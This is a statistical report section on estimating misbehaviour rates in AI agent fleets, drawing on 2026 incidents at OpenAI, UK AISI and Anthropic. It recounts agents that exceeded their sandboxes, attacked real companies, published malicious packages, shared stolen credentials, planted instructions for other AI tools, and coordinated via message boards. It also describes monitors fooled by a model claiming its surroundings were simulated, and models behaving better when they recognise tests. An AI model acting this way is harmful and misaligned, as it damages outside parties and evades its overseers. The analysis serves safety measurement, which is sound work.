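The shared frailty model leaves Cᵢ(t) out of this hazard. It treats instances as independent once Z is known, so an incident in one changes only the observer's estimate of the others' hazard. On 11 July, one agent's discovery gave the others an opportunity they had lacked, so their hazard itself rose.

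Incident times alone may not reveal the difference. With a gamma frailty, the hazard an observer should assign to each remaining member of a group is

h0(t) · (1 + θN) / (1 + θH_total)

where N is the number of incidents so far and H_total is the group's cumulative hazard, as before. Imagine a second fleet with no frailty, in which each incident really changes the other members' hazard so that it always equals this expression. Given the same record, both fleets have the same hazard at every moment, so every possible set of incident times is equally likely in either. Even data from a million groups could not distinguish them.

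The second fleet is contrived, because its hazard would also have to fall during quiet periods. But the example shows why a good fit and a large θ do not rule out contagion. If the operator blocked all communication, later incidents in the first fleet would be as likely as before, while an incident in the second would no longer raise the risk for other instances.

### When survivors take on the load

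Engineers have long studied systems in which one failure changes the failure rate of the remaining parts. If one of two pumps breaks down, the other has to do all the work and may wear out faster. In 1961, John Freund described a model in which each of two components has a new failure rate after the other fails.

*Reliability modelling incorporating load share and frailty* (Asha, Raja and Ravishanker, 2018) combines such a change with a shared frailty, Z. In simplified form, each component has hazard Z · h1 while both are working, and after one fails, the survivor's hazard is Z · h2. The frailty represents the components' shared environment, and the ratio of h2 to h1 measures the effect of the extra load.

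Suppose components share a load, h2 is twice h1, and there is no frailty. The survivor's hazard then doubles at the first failure, just as its estimated hazard would under a gamma frailty with θ = 1. Before that failure, the estimated hazard of pairs in which both components still work falls over time under the frailty model, but stays the same under load sharing with a constant h1. This difference helps tell the models apart only if the analyst can be confident that h1 is constant, because a baseline hazard that really falls would look like frailty.

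An AI fleet could literally share load. If an operator stops an instance after an incident and reassigns its work, the other instances inherit any task that encourages misbehavior. The model may need a different h2 for each kind of incident, because an agent that seizes the only available credential leaves the others fewer opportunities to misbehave, while one that publishes it gives them more.

### Separating frailty from contagion in corporate defaults

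Financial researchers have tried to separate these explanations in real data. When many companies default within a few months, a weak economy may have hurt them all, or one company's default may have harmed its lenders and suppliers.

In *Frailty Correlated Default* (2009), Duffie, Eckner and colleagues studied public nonfinancial companies in the United States from 1979 to 2004. They predicted each company's default rate from measured variables, including its stock return and how far its assets exceeded its debts. They added an unobserved factor that affected every company and could drift over time. When more companies defaulted than the measured variables predicted, the estimate of this factor rose.

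They found strong evidence for the hidden factor. Leaving it out made estimates of extreme losses on their test portfolios too low by about a factor of ten. But their model had no term for contagion, so if one default caused others, the estimate of the hidden factor could have included that effect.

Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018) included both in *Exploring the Sources of Default Clustering*. They modeled the overall default rate in the United States as the sum of a part due to measured economic conditions, a hidden part that drifts, and a part that jumps after each default and then fades. They rejected the hypothesis that defaults cluster only because companies share measured and hidden conditions. Contagion was an important source of clustering, and after they included it, no significant clustering remained unexplained.

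This result depends on assumptions about how the hidden factor moves. If it can only drift, a sudden rise in defaults just after another default looks like contagion, but a hidden factor that could jump might explain some of that rise. The researchers could not block news of a default or randomize which companies it reached, whereas an AI developer can do both with messages between agents.

### Before and after the first message

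A developer could test for contagion by comparing the hazard before and after an agent first receives another agent's message. The logs would need the following for every instance, including those that never receive one:

- when it started and stopped;
- when it first committed the violation being studied;
- when it first received information from another instance;
- its task, model version, instructions and permissions.

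The violation must be something an isolated agent could do, such as trying to leave its assigned environment. Joining an attack that agents organized on the message board would be a poor choice, because almost no agent could join before finding the board, and the hazard before exposure would be close to zero by definition. Reading the board should not count as the violation either, because exposure and violation would always coincide.

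A regression could take the form

hᵢ(t) = Z · W · exp(βEᵢ(t)) · h0(t)

Z is the frailty of the model version, and W is the frailty of the task. Eᵢ(t) is 0 until the instance first receives a message and 1 from then on, so exp(β) is the factor by which the hazard is multiplied once a message arrives. If t is wall time, h0(t) can absorb shocks that hit the whole fleet at once. A separate term, W, is needed for tasks because an impossible task affects only the instances working on it.

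An invented example shows why the task matters.

| Tasks | Incidents and instance-hours before a message | Incidents and instance-hours after | Ratio of hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 20 in 10,000 | 60 in 5,000 | 6 |
| Solvable | 18 in 90,000 | 6 in 5,000 | 6 |
| All together | 38 in 100,000 | 66 in 10,000 | 17 |

Within each type of task, a message multiplies the hazard by 6. Combining the task types raises the estimate to 17, because instances with impossible tasks are more likely both to find messages and to misbehave.

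The time before exposure has to stay in the "before" column. An agent that first reads a message in hour 40 must have gone 40 hours without an incident to be included in the "after" column, so counting those hours as exposed time would make messages look safer than they are.

Even within a task, agents that explore more widely may be more likely both to find a message and to misbehave. The best solution is to deliver messages at random, in a test environment with fake credentials and no route to real systems. Half the instances could receive messages immediately and the other half a day later. The marshmallow experiment randomly assigned whether peers were visible and found no detectable average effect, but those peers offered no new way to break a rule.

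The logs could then separate the accounts as follows, provided that nothing else differs between the instances compared.

| Comparison | Shared disposition | Common shock | Contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different versions on the same task, before any message | Hazards differ | No difference | No difference |
| One version on impossible and solvable tasks, before any message | No difference | Hazards differ | No difference |
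| Messages delivered or withheld at random | No difference | No difference | Hazards differ |

The July evidence suggests that more than one comparison would show a difference. The analyst could also check whether β varies between versions, which would indicate that models differ in how strongly they respond to other agents.

The July transcripts are enough for only part of this test. The investigators estimated when each agent first read the board and when it joined the attack, but nearly all of the transcripts came from agents that eventually found the board. To run the full test, OpenAI would have to add transcripts from agents that never found it.

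### Why 700 participants are not 700 incidents

Most of the 700 agents joined after learning what others had done, so entering them as 700 separate failures would give a misleading estimate of θ. If the failures were independent, the random error in the count would be only about 26, or 4%. But running the evaluation again without the crucial posts might have produced a handful of attacks, or none.

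The reports also lack the number of instances at risk. They give only "tens of thousands" for the launch and no count of agents for each model. About 95% of the participants came from one model, and, as with the hard drives, data from one group can't be used to estimate how much groups differ.

Adding quiet evaluations for comparison would not help much. Suppose an analyst has ten equal fleets, of which nine had no incidents and one had 700. The average is 70 and the sample variance is 49,000. The formula for overdispersed fleet counts, m + θm², then gives

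θ = (49,000 − 70) / 70² = 10.0

If 70 agents had taken part instead of 700, the estimate would be 9.9. With 20 fleets, one of which had all 700 incidents, it would be 20. The result depends almost entirely on how many fleets with no incidents the analyst chose to include, and it would be the same whether the 700 agents had acted separately or followed one leader.

It is more defensible to count this as one incident with 700 participants when studying whole evaluations. In a study of individual agents, the useful events are violations an agent committed before receiving any information from others. The agents that started separate message boards without knowing of each other might count as two such events. The reports do not give the number of other agents that broke rules on their own, and finding it would require reviewing the logs of agents that never reached the board.

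## Incident counts from reviewed transcripts and test runs

The Hugging Face reports left out most of the runs without incidents, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Two other organizations published totals alongside their incidents in the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on 122 runs of one evaluation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed about 141,000 of its own runs. Both sets of figures are too sparse to fit a shared frailty model properly, but they allow some of the necessary calculations.

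### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise on two simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July 2026. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

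If the 19 actions had fallen on the 122 runs independently, the number per run would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.156. A share exp(−0.156) of the runs, or 86%, would have had none, leaving about 18 affected runs instead of ten. A negative binomial distribution, the count version of the gamma frailty model, matches the 112 clean runs if

(1 + 0.156θ)^(−1/θ) = 112/122

This gives a θ of about 13. All estimates from AISI's counts are this report's own calculations. Each run has its own frailty in this calculation, so θ measures differences between runs rather than between model versions.

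Some of those differences come from the models. Mythos 5 had 17 actions in 43 runs. Under a Poisson distribution, 14 runs would be affected, but only nine were, and θ for these runs alone is about 4.

The actions also cluster because one plan can produce several of them. In the most serious run, described in The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target by infecting a real open-source program. It spent 34 hours trying. It submitted malicious code, vouched for the code from a second account, hid instructions for other AI tools in a public comment, and sent files to the program's maintainers. AISI warns against treating the 19 actions as separate incidents. This run can't account for all the clustering, because each of the other eight affected Mythos 5 runs had at least one action,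 so the busiest run had nine at most.

The same counts could arise because some runs are riskier than others or because a single plan can lead to several actions. Suppose that all runs are equally risky, that the number of plans per run follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.086, and that the number of actions per plan follows a logarithmic distribution with a mean of 1.8. The number of actions per run then has exactly the same negative binomial distribution as under the gamma frailty. Timing only the first action in each run avoids this problem, because each run then contributes at most one event, however many actions its plan produces.

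### First actions by model

| Model | Runs | Runs with an action | Share | Cumulative hazard per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.029 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Mythos 5 had about eight times the cumulative hazard of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, two equally risky models would show a gap this large about 2% of the time.

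But AISI's summary gives neither the lengths of the runs nor the times of the first actions. If the Mythos 5 runs lasted eight times as long, the two models would have had the same hazard per hour. The Hacker News also notes that AISI did not present the split as a comparison and has not established that the two models faced matching conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within its intended scope. If Mythos 5 got more of those prompts, part of its higher rate is due to the task rather than the model.

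The runs were not fully independent either. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one Mythos 5 agent published its GitHub login details so that agents in other runs could use the account, and some later agents did. Any incident that followed from this is partly contagion. But four Mythos 5 runs independently used public tunneling services to connect their attack tools to the internet, as did the GPT-5.6 Sol run. If tunneling were counted as the event, the shares would be 9% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a ratio of about three rather than seven.

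An estimate of how much the seven models differ has to treat each model's runs as a group. A rough gamma fit gives a θ of about 2, assuming that runs were independent and equally long and that the other five models split the remaining 44 runs equally. The 95% interval is from about 0.1 to more than 20. At the low end, an incident in one run would hardly change the risk for the same model's other runs, while at the high end it would multiply that risk by more than 20.

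### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into real systems during a hacking exercise. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

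The three incidents involved six runs. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose web address matched the name of the exercise's fictional target. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into a third organization's application.

Dividing three incidents by 141,006 runs gives 2.1 per 100,000. If incidents are independent, the 95% interval is 0.4 to 6.2. Counting the six affected runs instead doubles the rate to 4.3, but they provide less information than six independent events would, because four shared a task with the same misleading name. A task frailty would represent this clustering better than a high frailty for Opus 4.7. To estimate it, an analyst would need to know how many times Anthropic ran that exercise and whether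 other models attacked the same company.

The larger difficulty is that the denominator may include runs that were never at risk. An agent with no route to the internet cannot break into an outside company's systems, however reckless it is, so its hazard for this event is zero and its clean record provides no evidence about the model. The 141,006 runs were those in which Claude "could have obtained internet access". This is a narrower set than all evaluations, but some of the runs may not have had a live connection, and the July report does not give the number that did.

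The number matters a great deal, as the table shows. The last three rows are hypothetical.

| Denominator | Affected runs | Affected per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 481 million transcripts in a later, wider scan | 7 | 0.0015 |
| 141,006 runs in the first review | 6 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 runs with live access | 6 | 60 |
| 1,000 runs with live access | 6 | 600 |
| 100 runs with live access | 6 | 6,000 |

The first two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, although their counts of affected runs differ by only one. The wider scan included training environments and the logs of subordinate agents, most of which could never have had this kind of incident. AISI's runs all had internet access, and 8% of them had an unsanctioned action. Unsanctioned actions are a broader category than successful break-ins, so the 8% is not an estimate for Anthropic's runs, but it is a reason not to read 4.3 per 100,000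 as a model's tendency to misbehave.

Including unexposed runs can also create the appearance of frailty where none exists. Suppose two versions have the same hazard once they are online, but 2% of one version's runs have online access versus 20% of the other's. The second version will appear ten times as dangerous, and an analyst who leaves out access will estimate θ at about 0.67 when the true value is zero.

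Exposure can also change within a run. If an operator opens internet access on the second day, the instance should enter the risk set for this event only then.

### Incidents that a review misses

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company found them in August while assembling records for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In a later assessment, Anthropic described a wider scan of 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

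The fourth incident seems to come from outside the original set of 141,006, so an updated rate of four in 141,006 would be wrong. The denominator should also include the additional transcripts.

If the wider scan found everything, the first search caught three of the four incidents. With so few incidents, the 95% interval for the first search's detection rate runs from 19% to 99%. The wider scan could have missed incidents that look harmless to Claude, and its result gives no information about milder ones.

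Missed events make the time to first incident look too long. If reviewers find only half of each version's incidents, the estimated hazard is halved but θ stays roughly the same, provided incidents are rare. If they miss the first misbehavior in a run but catch a later one, the run still counts as an incident, but its recorded time is too late.

θ changes when a review misses more incidents in some versions than in others. Suppose one version has three times the hazard of another, but reviewers find 30% of its incidents and 90% of the safer version's. The two will appear equally risky, and the estimated θ will be zero instead of 0.25.

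Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and they would have missed Mythos 5's PyPI attack. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to treat the attack as harmless. A version of the model that rationalizes its actions well could therefore have more incidents but fewer recorded ones.

### Late discoveries and early stops

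The January incident was discovered about seven months after it happened. Anyone who analyzed Anthropic's data in July would have entered that run as clean or left it out. Newer versions have had less time for such discoveries, so they tend to look safer than older ones with the same hazard, which adds a spurious difference to θ. Analysts should count a run as clean only if someone has reviewed it, and record how thorough the review was.

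The event time has to be the time of the action. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, although the earliest dated from April. Using the discovery date would make incidents that happened months apart look like the result of a common shock.

Judgments about an incident can also change. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had said they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Some of these runs might have to be reclassified if the event were defined as "knowingly attacks a real system", but not if it were defined as "gains access to a system outside the exercise", which would have applied to them from the start.

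The analysis also depends on why each run ended. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and AISI terminated every run within an hour. These halts do little harm to the analysis if the data include the actual end times, but recording the halted runs as full-length runs without misbehavior would make the estimated hazard too low.

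Stopping only suspicious runs makes a version look safer than it is, and the size of this bias can differ between versions. Suppose two versions each have 100 runs, 20 of which would end in an incident without intervention. If a monitor stops ten of those 20 runs early for the first version but none for the second, the records will show ten incidents for the first and 20 for the second. Treating the stopped runs as ordinary censoring makes the second version look about twice as risky, when the versions actually differ in how well the monitor detects warning signs in their runs.

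This problem will grow if developers rely more on live blocking, which Anthropic found would reliably catch the behavior in its incidents. When a monitor blocks an unauthorized action, the analyst should count the attempt as the incident. When the monitor stops a run earlier because of worrying reasoning alone, the analyst should record the stop as a separate outcome and test how the results change if some of those runs are assumed to have gone on to misbehave.

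### What counts as the first incident

The transcript of Mythos 5's PyPI attack contains 1,881 numbered actions. The model reached the real internet at action 30, decided to upload a malicious package between actions 60 and 69, and spent most of the run trying to get an account. Around action 1,400, it published a package that real machines installed. It then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database, and it was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

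The time to first incident could be 30 actions or about 1,400, depending on the definition. A run that ended at action 500 would contain an incident under the first definition but be censored under the second. For early warning, an attempt to leave the assigned environment is a better event to track than a successful attack, because success also depends on obstacles such as PyPI's registration checks.

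An analyst interested in total harm would want the later incidents too, and can extend the model to

h_k(t | Z, V) = Z · V · h_k0(t)

Here Z is the version's frailty, V is the run's own frailty, and h_k0 is the baseline hazard of the kth incident among runs that have already had k − 1 incidents. In 1981, Prentice, Williams and Peterson introduced models with a separate baseline for each successive event but no frailties. If the first unauthorized action makes a second more likely, the second baseline will be higher than the first.

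V and the rising baseline can explain the same data, because the runs that reach a second incident are mostly those with a high V. Leaving out V overstates how much an agent's first violation raises its risk of another. Using the same baseline for all incidents counts the effect of a continuing plan as part of V, as in the θ of 13 for AISI's runs. Entering each of Mythos 5's 17 actions as the first incident of a separate run would also make its hazard estimate look more precise than nine affected runs can justify.

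An experiment by Anthropic held V fixed by replaying the same transcripts. Shortly before the point where Mythos 5 took a harmful action, researchers inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. It never stopped without a reminder.

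Differences between runs cannot explain this decline. Anthropic suspects momentum, in which a model continues a course of action because it has already been following it. A simpler possibility is that models give less weight to an instruction as more text follows it, whatever they have done since. Comparing these runs with ones where unrelated, harmless turns follow the reminder would help distinguish the two explanations.

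### Replays with a known denominator

Researchers know the denominator in replays and simulations because they set the number of runs and what each run can do. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted AISI's most serious run from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

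Every replay starts from a situation that the researchers chose because the original run went wrong there. Most runs may never reach a similar situation, so the 83% does not estimate how often Mythos 5 attacks real projects. The gap between models is more informative because they all received the same history, but Mythos 5 produced that history, and another model might not have.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built 100 simulated scenarios in which eight models could attempt an attack on software unrelated to their task. This design is close to what a shared frailty fit needs, because every model faced the same scenarios and an analyst can therefore separate a risky model from a tempting scenario. Repeated runs with recorded times would also show when attacks begin. But eight models are too few to estimate θ precisely, as in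 the marshmallow experiment.

Simulated rates are also biased, because models that recognize an alignment test generally refrain from attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues found more of this awareness in newer Anthropic models. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the original incident because it recognized the simulation too often. A version could therefore have a lower hazard in simulation than on a real assignment, and the resulting θ would partly reflect how well each version recognizes a test.

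### The records a fit would need

Incident databases are built to help readers find and compare incidents, so they have no rows for runs that stayed within their limits. The AI Incident Database has one entry for AISI's 19 actions, which lists the developers, the deployer, the parties harmed and the systems involved. The OECD's *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an entry on another case, classifies the industries, the types of harm and the system's task.

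A survival analysis needs one row for every run, including the clean ones:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model version and checkpoint | Defines the groups that share a frailty |
| Start and end, in wall time and actions | Gives the time at risk on either clock |
| Task, instructions and permissions | Separates the version's frailty from the task's |
| Periods when the event was possible | Removes time with no internet access or other opportunity |
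| First event, its definition and its time | Supplies the outcome, with later events listed separately |
| Date and method of review | Shows whether "no incident" means that someone looked |
| Reason for stopping | Distinguishes completion, time-outs, general halts and monitor stops |
| Links to other runs | Identifies shared accounts, messages, files and targets |

For AISI's 122 runs, this file would be short. It would show whether Mythos 5's first actions came early or late, whether they followed the faulty prompts, and which of the nine affected runs had used another agent's account. The two ranges also need separate labels, because AISI's summary does not divide the ten affected runs between them. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the attempt to infect the open-source program took place on the range called DL-v2.

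Anthropic has withheld most of its incident transcripts to protect the organizations that its models attacked, but the table could still be published, since it requires no transcripts and could replace each target's name with a code. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the periods in which its incidents occurred. If these include the clean runs with live internet access, METR could count those runs and supply the denominator missing from the July report.
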